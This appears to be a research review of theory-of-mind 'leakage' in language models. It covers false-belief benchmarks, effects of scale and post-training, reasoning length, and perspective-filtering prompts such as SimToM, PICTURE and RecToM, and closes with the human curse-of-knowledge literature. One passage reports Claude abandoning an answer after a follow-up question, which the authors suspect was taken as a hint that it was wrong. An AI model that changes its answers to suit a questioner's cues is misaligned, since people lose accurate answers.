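Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models from five families on 192 short passages. In one story, David puts wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge. There are 12 such stories, each in 16 versions that combine four choices:

- David is either away or present when Marta moves the wine.
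- The passage ends either with "David thinks the wine is in the" or with a phrase about his actions, such as "David looks for the wine in the".
- Either the garage or the fridge is the first location in the passage.
- Either the garage or the fridge is the last location before the final sentence.

The last two choices make sure that a model can't do well just by repeating the first or last location it read. The models did not have to write an answer. Trott and colleagues took the probability that each model gave to the two locations as the next word and calculated

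log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge).

A positive value means the model favours the garage, which is correct if David was away. A negative value means it favours the fridge, which is correct if he was present and a leak if he was away.

In 14 of the 41 models (34%), the log odds depended reliably on whether David saw the move, always in the right direction. A model could meet this weak requirement and still leak every time, by favouring the fridge in both cases but less strongly when David was away. Average accuracy was 56.4%, while guessing would score 50%. The best models, all versions of OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who each read one passage.

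Accuracy was about 8 points higher for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. But model size, the amount of training text, and instruction training together explained less than half of the variation between models, and only size had a clear effect. OLMo 2 13B did better than the larger OLMo 2 32B. Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger models, most of them with about 70 billion parameters, which scored between 57.8% and 73.4%, still below human accuracy.

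### Fewer leaks but more ignorance errors

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same 192 passages to 17 open-weight models. Larger models did better on the half in which the character had missed the move but worse on the half in which he had seen it. Overall accuracy combines the two halves, so it doesn't show which kind of error becomes rarer as models grow.

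The table shows the error rates for the OLMo 2 family at the end of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Each rate is a percentage of 48 passages.

| Model | Leaks, without "thinks" | Ignorance errors, without "thinks" | Leaks, with "thinks" | Ignorance errors, with "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 75 | 23 | 71 | 25 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 96 | 0 | 44 | 31 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 46 | 10 | 6 | 81 |
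| OLMo 2 32B | 17 | 25 | 2 | 65 |

Without "thinks", leaks rise from 75% to 96% and then fall to 17% as model size increases. The smallest model chose the fridge, the real location, about three-quarters of the time whether or not David had seen the move, so there is no sign that it took his knowledge into account. The 7B model chose the fridge almost every time, like model A in the first section. The 32B model chose it in 17% of passages when David was away and 75% when he was present, so it told the two cases apart better than the smaller models did.

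The drop in leaks is less impressive with "thinks". The 13B model leaked in only 6% of passages, but it made ignorance errors in 81%. It behaved almost like model B, which always names the original location.

Trott and colleagues found that both people and models chose the original location more often after "thinks". The effect was stronger in larger models, and the effect in people was about average for the models. This is probably because speakers tend to use "think" when a belief is uncertain or wrong. Someone who knew that the wine was in the fridge, and that David knew it too, would normally say "David knows". A model can learn this association from text alone. But whether David had seen the move affected people's answers more than any model's.

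To test the influence of the word "thinks", Kouwenhoven and colleagues calculated the average difference in OLMo 2 7B Instruct's activations between passages with and without the word, then added that difference while the model processed passages without it. This made leaks rarer and ignorance errors more common, as the word itself does. A test whose questions are always about what a character thinks will therefore tend to find fewer leaks than one whose questions are about what the character will do.

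### Why leaks can grow with size

In Zhang's role-play scenes, net use of speech in a language the character didn't know rose from 14 points in the 0.8B-parameter Qwen3.5 model to 83 in the 9B model. In the Gemma-4 family, it rose from 13 points in the smallest model to 70 at 12B, then fell to 46 at 31B.

Leaks can grow in this way because a model has to understand a hidden fact before it can leak it, which is why Zhang checked his models' translations. Suppose that k is the share of cases in which a model understands the fact, and w is the share of those cases in which it correctly withholds the fact from a character who lacks access. Then

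leak rate = k × (1 − w).

Greater size can raise both k and w. If k rises first, leaks become more common, then rarer once w catches up. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this. The last column assumes a two-option test, where a model that doesn't have the fact guesses and is wrong half the time.

| Model | Understands the fact (k) | Withholds it (w) | Leaks in free speech | Errors with two options |
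|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 0% | 10% | 55% |
| Medium | 90% | 20% | 72% | 77% |
| Large | 99% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

In free-form speech, the small model leaks as rarely as the large one, but only because it usually fails to understand the privileged fact. A control in which the character has access to the fact would distinguish the two models, because the small model could state it in only about 10% of cases. When there are two options to choose from, the small model guesses and scores near 50%, so the rise in errors looks smaller.

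In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) provide some evidence that story comprehension develops before reasoning about beliefs. They tested saved copies of OLMo 2 13B from different points in its training on the same stories, adding questions such as where the object ended up. Accuracy on these questions generally improved earlier than accuracy on beliefs, and reached a higher level.

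The model still misunderstood parts of the story. When asked who had put the object in its first location, it tended to name the character who later moved it. It also made an ignorance error about that character. After "Marta thinks", it favoured the garage, although Marta had moved the wine to the fridge herself. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake about Mark and the cat.

Leakage of secrets in creative writing also rises with model size, although keeping a secret doesn't require the model to reason about anyone's beliefs. In the secret-word experiment by Holtzman and West, stories by Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters did not give the secret away. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the stories, guesses of the secret word were right 84% of the time. For the Gemma 3 family, guesses were right 59% of the time with the 4B model and 83% to 84% of the time with the 12B and 27B models.

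Holtzman and West suggest that larger models pay more attention to the instructions containing the secret and can write a wider variety of stories, which gives the secret more choices to influence. Some of the rise could also come from larger models being better guessers, because by default the same model wrote the stories and guessed the secret.

### How much of the curve researchers have measured

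It is well established that leakage in role-play rises with model size for Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, but the cause is less certain. The smallest models leak little, possibly because they don't understand the speech. This explanation is an inference, because Zhang's translation checks covered only the 11 main models, which don't include the smallest ones.

The role-play evidence within a model family for the later fall in leakage comes from one comparison, between Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B. The size of the fall depends on the prompt. It was steeper for unheard speech in the second study's format, but changing the layout there made the larger model leak again, so the fall may not carry over to other prompts.

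Without "thinks", leaks both rose and fell as model size increased within the OLMo 2 family. However, these results cover only four models and 12 basic stories, and the rise started from a model that already named the real location most of the time. With "thinks", leaks fell with each increase in model size.

### Separating size from training

Comparing models within one family comes closest to isolating the effect of size, because they usually share much of their training method. Researchers can compare models of similar size to isolate the effect of training.

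Rivière and colleagues compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family trained on roughly a tenth as much text. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance on the belief questions. OLMo 2 1B did not benefit from the additional text, but the 7B and 13B models improved late in pre-training. Size and training text therefore seem to help only in combination, which may be why Trott and colleagues found no clear effect of training text when they estimated its contribution separately from size. The two families also differ in other ways, so the amount of text may not explain the whole difference in their results.

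*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* compares successive releases of open-weight models, and compares models before and after post-training, in which developers train a model to answer questions and follow instructions. The Llama and Mistral models it tests all have about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The comprehension test has 20 factual questions, such as which room a stethoscope was in at first. The paper calls these true-belief questions, although they are not about anyone's beliefs.

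The false-belief test uses 160 behaviour questions from SimpleToM. In each one the wrong option is a leak, as in the story about Mary and the mouldy crisps. The score is the probability a model gives to the correct option, so a model that gives both options equal probability scores 0.5. The false-belief scores in this table are averages over two sets of 80 questions.

| Model | Comprehension, before post-training | Comprehension, after | False belief, before post-training | False belief, after |
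|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The paper concludes that reading comprehension improved and theory of mind did not keep pace. Between the post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, comprehension rose from 0.58 to 0.85, but the false-belief score fell from 0.38 to 0.21, so the newer model favoured the leaked answer more strongly. This is what the comprehension argument predicts, and the two models differed little in size.

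Another possible explanation is that post-training teaches models to prefer the responsible action, such as reporting contaminated food, regardless of who knows about the danger. The decline was also not universal. Llama 3.1 recovered some of the loss, and false-belief scores tended to improve over successive Mistral releases.

Post-training had a different effect on the stories about moved objects. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that instruction training made leaks less common in passages without "thinks", while models with additional training for reasoning leaked more there. Rivière and colleagues also found that post-training markedly reduced such leaks in OLMo 2 13B. Post-training can therefore raise or lower the leak rate, depending on the kind of training and the test.

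The effects of size and training are hard to separate in proprietary models because developers rarely publish details of either. Comparisons between models from the same company also conflict. Holtzman and West take Anthropic's Sonnet models to be smaller than its Opus models, although Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes. In Zhang's role-play scenes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked more than Claude Opus 5.5. In the secret-word stories, which used an earlier generation, Opus 4.6 leaked more than Sonnet 4.6, with correct guesses in 78% of cases compared with 70%.

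## Chain-of-thought reasoning and perspective filtering

Users can't change a model's size or training, but they can have it reason in writing before it answers (chain of thought) or give it only the part of a story that a character knows (perspective filtering).

### How writing can help or hurt

A model's written reasoning becomes part of the input for its answer. In the story about John's cat, the model might write that John was at school when Mark moved the cat. This makes it explicit that John did not see the move and favours the answer "basket". But the model might also write that the cat is now in the box, which repeats the hidden fact just before it answers. On SimpleToM, GPT-4o's reasoning similarly discussed the snake in the toolbox without addressing how the neighbour could know about it.

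Results from Jeon and Lee are consistent with both effects. They told four models to think step by step about ToMi's false-belief questions, which offer two locations as answers. Accuracy rose from 80% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 33% to 39% for Llama 2 7B, but fell from 65% to 55% for GPT-3.5 and from 39% to 32% for Llama 2 13B. The two models that got worse therefore chose the object's real location more often when they reasoned first. On FANToM's false-belief questions, all four models improved, and GPT-3.5 rose from 11% to 49%. Kim and colleagues found that chain of thought made models more likely to say on FANToM that someone did not know, which may explain part of that gain.

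### Longer reasoning and nested beliefs

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested nine models on three benchmarks to see whether models trained to reason at length do better on theory of mind. In HiToM's stories, characters move an object, leave the room and sometimes deceive each other. The questions range from where the object is (order 0) to where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is (order 4), and the model chooses from a list of up to 15 places. ToMATO uses conversations between role-playing models, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states.

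The reasoning models beat their direct-answering counterparts in all five comparisons on ToMBench, lost all five on ToMATO and won two of five on HiToM. These overall results hide a difference between simple and nested beliefs. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the direct-answering model and then of the reasoning model, in per cent:

| Models compared | HiToM, order 1 | ToMATO, first-order belief | ToMBench, belief | HiToM, order 4 |
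|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 69.2 / 91.2 | 84.4 / 86.6 | 90.9 / 92.3 | 38.3 / 46.7 |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 69.2 / 73.1 | 84.4 / 85.1 | 90.9 / 91.6 | 38.3 / 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 65.0 / 76.2 | 82.6 / 78.9 | 81.2 / 90.2 | 60.8 / 19.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 66.7 / 67.9 | 71.7 / 71.9 | 65.6 / 83.3 | 36.7 / 20.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 62.9 / 77.5 | 77.3 / 77.3 | 84.6 / 87.2 | 40.4 / 44.6 |

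Reasoning rarely hurt and often helped on questions about what one character believes, the kind that produced most of the leaks described so far. The large losses were on fourth-order questions, where R1 scored 41 points below DeepSeek-V3.

Gong and colleagues then varied how much the models reasoned. On HiToM, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. The setting made little difference on the other two benchmarks. For open-weight models, the researchers cut off the reasoning at a fixed length and forced an answer. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on HiToM, compared with 48.1% with normal reasoning and 55.8% with reasoning off. The benefit was small on ToMATO, where a limit of 1,000 tokens raised Qwen3-32B's score from 71.4% to 72.8%, still slightly below its 73.2% with reasoning off.

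Gong and colleagues also removed the answer options from HiToM, so the models had to name a place themselves. R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and that of Qwen3-8B with reasoning from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. They conclude that reasoning models given options search for a justification for one of them instead of following the story from the beginning.

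They recommend moderate reasoning overall. As further support, they told models that normally answer directly to think step by step. On HiToM, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B from 52.5% to 64.7%. Both starting scores are lower than the same models' scores in the main comparison, 69.4% and 58.6%. Measured from those scores, the gains are about 3 and 6 points.

### Could unfinished answers explain the drop?

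R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at lengths of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which Gong and colleagues take as a sign that long reasoning goes astray. But they also report limiting output to 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed it. English text has roughly four characters per token, so a response cut off at this limit would be about 8,000 characters long, close to where the errors cluster.

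A model that runs out of space while reasoning may never give an answer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) measured this on school maths problems with a limit of 512 tokens. The model was right in 99.0% of the cases where it finished and in 31.8% of those where the limit cut it off. If ρ is the share of responses cut off, and accuracy is *a* for finished responses and *b* for the others, then

overall accuracy = (1 − ρ) × *a* + ρ × *b*.

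Suppose R1 correctly answered 60.8% of the fourth-order questions it finished, matching DeepSeek-V3's accuracy, and was wrong on all those it did not finish. If the limit cut off 68% of its responses, it would score about 19.5%, almost the same as the 19.6% that Gong and colleagues measured.

Unfinished answers could also explain several of the other results. Forcing an answer after 1,500 tokens leaves the model room to give one. Removing the options may shorten the reasoning if models would otherwise go through them one by one. Higher effort makes o3 reason longer, which would leave more answers unfinished if the limit included its hidden reasoning.

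However, this explanation is unproven. Gong and colleagues don't report how many responses ended early, and a caption in their paper says the original runs had no token limit, which contradicts the stated setting. Shortening the reasoning can also help models that had enough room to finish it. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), models first completed their reasoning, and the researchers then kept only the first 75%, 50% or 25% of it. The more they cut, the more of the originally wrong answers became right. But when they kept only a quarter, more than half of the originally correct answers became wrong. Rerunning HiToM with a much higher limit would show how much of the drop remains.

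### Which errors reasoning changes

Even if longer reasoning does lower accuracy on HiToM, the scores don't show that it causes leaks. There are up to 15 places to choose from, so a wrong answer may name the object's real location, a place it was at another time, or a place it never was. Gong and colleagues read the reasoning behind wrong answers and found several kinds of mistake. In one, a model concludes that a character, Owen, knows about the last move although he had already left. In another, the model attributes its own knowledge of the object's location to a character. Both would be leaks, but models also chose places because they sounded plausible and treated characters' claims as facts. The researchers don't say how often each mistake occurred.

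Separate scores for true and false beliefs are available for a reworded version of ToMi. Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published them in 2025, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reproduces them. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
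| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |

More reasoning effort almost eliminated o3-mini's errors on false beliefs but doubled its errors on true beliefs, so its average did not change. At high effort it behaved much like model B from the first section, which never leaks because it treats everyone as uninformed. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because more effort reduced o1's errors on true beliefs and hardly affected its errors on false beliefs. But at high effort o1 was still wrong about half of the characters who knew where the object was. Part of the apparent improvement over GPT-4o therefore comes from a greater tendency to treat characters as uninformed.

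### Reasoning on newly altered stories

In the same paper, Ian de Haan, Peter van der Putten and Max van Duijn report an experiment in which reasoning helped. They wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because newer models may have seen his originals in training. In one, Jake puts children's toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself and later reads the label. The researchers asked two questions about each of seven stories and gave full marks only if both the answer and the explanation were right. This table averages the two questions, with 1 as the best possible score:

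| Story | Claude, thinking on | Claude, thinking off | GPT-5 | Grok 3 mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jake can see through the box | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Jake cannot read a road sign | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A friend has told Jake what is in the box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Jake filled and labelled the box | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A flower moves between transparent containers | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
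| A flower moves from on top of a chest to on top of a suitcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone phones to announce the move | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Claude scored only three points higher out of 14 with thinking on than with thinking off. The scoring also favoured Claude with thinking off, because it got a follow-up question that Claude with thinking on did not. Claude with thinking off first answered that Jake would believe the label on his own box, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and received half marks.

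De Haan and colleagues interpret the gain as robustness, meaning that reasoning training helps models more reliably find solutions they could already reach. Claude's correction fits this view because Claude made it with thinking off. However, its reply began "You're right to question this!", so it may have taken the follow-up as a hint that it was wrong. De Haan and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a reasoning model and its base model get several attempts at each question, to see whether the base model eventually solves the same ones. Claude with thinking off is not the base model, because it has had the same training as Claude with thinking on.

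In six of the seven stories, the character knows the truth or could see it, so a wrong answer would be an ignorance error. Only the road sign story could produce a leak, which would happen if the model had Jake turn the right way using a sign he can't read. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether reasoning prevents leaks. It does show that reasoning doesn't always push models towards assuming ignorance, although it seems to have done so with o3-mini.

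No model fully solved either story about the flower. The expected answer is that Adu, on coming home, sees where the flower is now. Claude reasoned that this was a classic false-belief task and that Adu would look where he had left it. De Haan and colleagues think that solving these stories requires picturing the scene. But in the text, Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and he is never described as looking at the flower. So "where he left it" is a defensible answer to where he will look as he comes in. De Haan and colleagues report no human answers to the new stories, and people failed on half of Ullman's alterations.

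The two studies are compatible if we account for the type of question. The altered stories are a few sentences long, with questions about what one character thinks or will do. On HiToM's questions about one character, reasoning also helped every model that Gong and colleagues tested. The losses they found were on questions about nested beliefs, where the models have much more to work out and might run out of space. Neither study counts leaks, and 14 questions are too few to estimate the benefit precisely.

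### Filtering the story

De Haan and colleagues noticed that Claude sometimes lists what each character knows without being told to. SimToM, a method that Wilf and colleagues published in 2024, makes this a separate step:

1. The model reads the story and writes out only the events that the character knows about.
2. In a new prompt, the model answers the question from this shortened story, without seeing the original.

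If the first step works, the story about the cat no longer mentions Mark or the box. The model then has no privileged information to leak, and the basket is the only location left in the story for it to name.

Jeon and Lee compared SimToM with other prompts, including their own method, PICTURE, which they published in August 2026. The table gives accuracy on false-belief questions, in per cent:

| Model and prompt | BigToM | ToMi | FANToM |
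|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct answer | 41.1 | 64.6 | 10.8 |
| GPT-3.5, think step by step | 56.1 | 55.3 | 49.1 |
| GPT-3.5, SimToM | 70.4 | 81.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3.5, SimToM, then think step by step | 74.2 | 81.5 | 52.8 |
| GPT-3.5, PICTURE | 86.0 | 83.5 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 88.6 | 80.2 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o, think step by step | 90.2 | 83.3 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o, SimToM | 91.5 | 88.1 | 79.6 |
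| GPT-4o, PICTURE | 96.5 | 90.5 | 91.5 |

On ToMi, SimToM raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 16 points, while chain-of-thought prompting lowered it by 9. SimToM helped GPT-3.5 much less on FANToM's long conversations.

The method depends on the model writing a correct filter. Jeon and Lee checked GPT-3.5's filters by hand for 50 false-belief questions from ToMi. In 18% of them the model kept an event the character didn't know about, and in 30% it deleted one the character did know about.

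If filtering leaves in an event the character doesn't know about, the model can do worse than it would with the full story. In one example from BigToM, a baker named Amaury takes a jar of raisins from the pantry, and his assistant accidentally swaps it for a jar of sultanas. The story ends by saying that Amaury does not notice the swap. GPT-3.5's filtered version kept the swap but dropped that last sentence, so the second prompt contained no evidence that Amaury was unaware of it. The model answered that he believed the jar held sultanas.

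Deleting too much of the story causes a different problem. In one ToMi story, Liam is in the front yard with a radish in a crate, and Owen moves the radish to a bottle after Liam leaves. GPT-3.5 reduced this to two sentences, in which Liam enters the yard and leaves it. It then answered that Liam would look in the bottle. This answer is scored as a leak, but the shortened story mentioned neither container. The crate and the bottle appeared only as answer options, so the model had no information to choose between them.

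A filter that deletes too much should do the most damage when the character knows the truth, because removing the event that informed him leaves him with an outdated belief. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested SimToM on newer models, and its results for the open-weight model Gemma-4-26B fit this prediction. On BigToM, the model's accuracy on true beliefs was 88.0% with chain of thought but only 78.5% with SimToM, while its accuracy on false beliefs hardly changed, from 98.5% to 97.5%. GPT-5.4's accuracy on true beliefs did not fall, probably because it writes better filters.

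### Stating what the character does not know

PICTURE leaves the whole story in the prompt and instructs the model to work out what the character does and does not know, then think step by step. A second prompt asks for the final answer based on this reasoning. PICTURE builds on the earlier finding that adding phrases such as "Liam does not know that" to a story reduces leaks, but it has the model supply those statements itself.

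For the radish story, GPT-3.5 went through the events in order and noted after each one whether Liam knew about it. It wrote that Owen moved the radish to the bottle, that Liam did not know this, and that he would therefore look in the crate. This suggests that repeating the hidden fact shortly before answering doesn't have to cause a leak if the model also states who is unaware of it.

PICTURE beat the best competing prompt by an average of 7.3 points on false-belief questions across four models and three benchmarks. The instruction to think step by step doesn't explain all of this advantage. When Jeon and Lee added it to SimToM and tested GPT-3.5, SimToM still scored 12 points below PICTURE on BigToM, though only 2 points below on ToMi.

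They attribute the advantage to PICTURE's freer format, which lets the model explain, whereas SimToM makes it copy out part of the story. The model can also correct itself while explaining. In the story about the baker, GPT-3.5 first leaked knowledge by writing that Amaury "is also aware that his assistant accidentally replaced the raisin jar". It then noted that, according to the story, he had not noticed, and gave the right answer. SimToM's second prompt doesn't allow this kind of correction because it no longer includes the original story.

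In the 50 questions that Jeon and Lee checked by hand, GPT-3.5 with PICTURE still treated unknown events as known in 2% of cases and known events as unknown in 6%. Errors are more common outside this simple test. With PICTURE, GPT-3.5 got 42% of FANToM's false-belief questions wrong, and GPT-4o got 8.5% wrong. PICTURE also did less well on beliefs about beliefs. On OpenToM, a benchmark with longer stories, GPT-3.5 scored 85.4 out of 100 on questions about where a character thinks an object is, but 62.0 on questions about what one character thinks another thinks.

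### Building one perspective inside another

Filtering a story for a single character can give the wrong answer to a nested question. Suppose John secretly watches through the window while Mark moves the cat from the basket to the box. John now knows that the cat is in the box, but Mark thinks John still believes it is in the basket. If the question is where Mark thinks John will look, filtering the story for John gives "box", but the correct answer is "basket".

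In June 2026 Lei and colleagues introduced RecToM, a method that builds John's perspective from within Mark's:

1. The model turns each sentence into facts, such as who is in the room and where the cat is. Ordinary program code combines these into a record of the situation after every event.
2. The model judges what Mark could observe. The record of his perspective leaves out John at the window, because Mark didn't see him.
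3. The model builds John's perspective from Mark's record instead of the original story. In that record John was away during the move, so he still believes that the cat is in the basket.
4. The model answers a plain question, "Where is the cat?", from the end of John's record.

At moments when a character can't see the situation, the record keeps their last belief and changes it only if they observe something relevant. If *s* is the situation at time *t*, *e* is the event the character observed (if any) and *b* is the character's belief, then

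*b*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) if the character can see the situation,
*b*(*t*) = update(*b*(*t* − 1), *e*(*t*)) if not.

Lei and colleagues prove that beliefs built this way obey KD45, a standard logic of belief in which, for instance, a character never believes both a statement and its opposite. The proof guarantees that the beliefs are consistent, but not that the model correctly identified who saw what.

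The table compares accuracy for three methods on 400 questions from HiToM and 324 from FANToM, in per cent:

| Model | HiToM, chain of thought | HiToM, SimToM | HiToM, RecToM | FANToM, chain of thought | FANToM, SimToM | FANToM, RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.8 | 89.8 | 100 | 88.0 | 93.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3 | 91.3 | 98.5 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.5 | 90.8 | 100 | 81.5 | 86.1 | 89.8 |
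| Gemma-4-26B | 76.0 | 83.8 | 99.5 | 68.8 | 75.3 | 86.1 |

SimToM added little or nothing to chain of thought for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B on HiToM, while RecToM nearly eliminated the errors of all four models. When Lei and colleagues removed RecToM's record of facts and kept only a list of the events each character had observed, accuracy on HiToM fell by 4 to 11 points. Tracking what a character continues to believe therefore improves accuracy beyond what filtering achieves. When the model rather than program code updated the facts, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points.

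RecToM's near-perfect scores depend on clear rules, and the method is meant for tests whose description specifies what characters can observe. In HiToM, for example, characters see what happens in a room while they are in it, and only the participants hear a private message. What a character knows in FANToM's conversations is more a matter of judgement, and many of the remaining errors there are leaks. The models sometimes assumed that a character who heard only the end of a discussion had heard all of it, or that a latecomer knew an earlier fact because later remarks were related to it. RecToM also uses many more tokens than chain of thought. GPT-5.4 used about 6,600 per HiToM question with RecToM, compared with 600 with chain of thought.

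Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy in these experiments. With RecToM, GPT-5.4 scored 100% on HiToM at every effort setting, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from 97.3% at low effort to 98.5% at high. This doesn't contradict the drop that Gong and colleagues measured in o3, because RecToM divides a nested question into simple ones. But with ordinary chain of thought, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B still scored about 84% and 85% on fourth-order questions, far above R1's 19.6%, so not all reasoning models collapse on deeply nested beliefs.

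### Filtering as a test of what causes an error

Filtering can also show where an error comes from, because a researcher can ask the same question with and without the hidden fact. If the model answers "box" after reading the full story and "basket" after the sentence about the box is removed, that sentence was causing the error. Jung and colleagues used this comparison to show that the hidden sentences caused the errors in their false-belief stories, and removing missed events had the same effect in role-play.

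The test works only if the filter is correct, so the researcher needs labels for who perceived what. When the model writes the filter, a wrong answer may come from a bad filter, as with Liam's radish, where the hidden fact was already gone. The second prompt must also leave out the full story. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) uses a version of SimToM that adds the model's notes on each character's perspective but keeps the original story, with an instruction to rely only on the notes. An improvement under that version could show that the notes help, but not that the hidden fact caused the earlier errors, because it is still in the prompt. Filtering also can't test facts that the model learned in training, because it can't remove them.

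As with Lucas's boots, a model can also answer correctly from a filtered story without considering the character. Deleting an irrelevant event of similar length instead of the move would show whether the shorter text alone makes the question easier. A true-belief version, in which the character knows about the move and a correct filter keeps it in the story, would show whether the model still names the new location.

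## Comparison with the human curse of knowledge

Psychologists also measure the curse of knowledge by asking the same question with and without the hidden fact, usually to different groups. In an early experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas, and some of them also learned how it had ended. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* (Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein, 2016) reports that those who knew the outcome thought uninformed people would be more likely to predict it.

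The bias also distorts people's memory of their own earlier views. Before President Nixon visited the Soviet Union, participants in another experiment estimated the chances of various results, such as a joint space programme. Once they knew what had happened, they tended to remember their estimates for the actual results as higher than they were.

### An error that children make in one direction

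In *Children Are Cursed* (2003), Susan Birch and Paul Bloom tested children aged three to five for the curse of knowledge. The children saw toys with something hidden inside and met a puppet called Percy, who had looked inside only some of the toys. In half of the trials, the child also looked inside the toy. The children then said whether Percy knew what each toy contained.

The children overestimated what Percy knew when they knew the contents themselves, but they did not underestimate his knowledge when they didn't. General egocentrism would produce both errors, because a child who assumes that everyone's mind is like their own would also expect Percy to share their ignorance.

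The bias shrank between the ages of three and five, when children begin to pass false-belief tasks. Many psychologists think that children of this age acquire a new understanding of what a belief is. In *When Knowledge Is a Curse* (2005), Birch proposes instead that younger children have a stronger form of a bias that adults also have.

### Vicki's violin

If Birch is right, adults should make the same error in a weaker form. Adults rarely fail a task with two containers, so Birch and Bloom used a more sensitive measure in *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs* (2007). Vicki puts her violin in the blue one of four containers and goes outside. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container, then rearranges all four so that the red one stands where the blue one was. Participants give the percentage chance that Vicki will look first in each container.

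The story had three versions, which differed only in what participants learned about the violin's new location. Vicki doesn't know about the move in any version, so she should look in the blue container. The table shows the average rating for the red container in the original experiment and in seven larger experiments from *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014). The last column weights those seven by number of participants.

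| What participants know | Original experiment | Seven later experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The violin is in "another container" | 23% | 21% |
| The violin is in the red container, which stands in the blue one's old place | 34% | 26% |
| The violin is in the purple container, which stands elsewhere | 19% | 21% |

In the original experiment, knowing that the violin was in the red container raised the rating for red by 11 percentage points and lowered the rating for blue from 71% to 59%. Knowing that it was in the purple container did not significantly change the ratings for purple or blue. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowing where an object is biases adults when the character could plausibly look there. Vicki might go to the red container because it stands where she left her violin, but she has no such reason to try the purple one.

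Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt found that both effects were much smaller than in the original experiment. They measured the effects with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual answers. The effect of knowing that the violin was in the red container fell from 0.47 to 0.20. The effect of plausibility, which compares the red and purple versions, fell from 0.65 to 0.24. With about 50 people per version, the original experiment had only about a 17% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20.

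They also questioned whether a higher rating for red always reflects the participant's knowledge. In one experiment, participants read that Denise rearranged the containers but read nothing about the violin moving. They still gave red 29%, compared with 22% when they knew the violin was in "another container". Across all seven experiments, knowing the violin was in the red container did not reliably lower the rating for blue.

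In *A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty?*, Samuel (2022) found no reliable effect of knowing an object's exact location. In his version, a father called Paul leaves a ball in a blue box and his children move it. Across two experiments with 552 participants, those who knew the ball was in the red box rated that box only 2 to 4 points higher than those who didn't. But participants who knew only that the ball had moved gave about 20% to the two boxes unconnected with it, twice as much as the others did. They may have attributed their own uncertainty to Paul.

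Samuel suggests that presentation matters. Most earlier studies asked for the red container's rating first and showed the character standing next to it, which could draw attention to that container. However, Farrar and Ostojić varied the order of the ratings in three large experiments and still found the original effect in two, with mixed results in the third. The effect on adults' false-belief reasoning is probably real, but it is small and sensitive to task details.

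The wider bias, in which people overestimate how predictable a known outcome was, has stronger evidence. According to Ghrear and colleagues' 2016 review, it appears across cultures and many kinds of task, and persists when researchers warn participants about it or pay them to avoid it.

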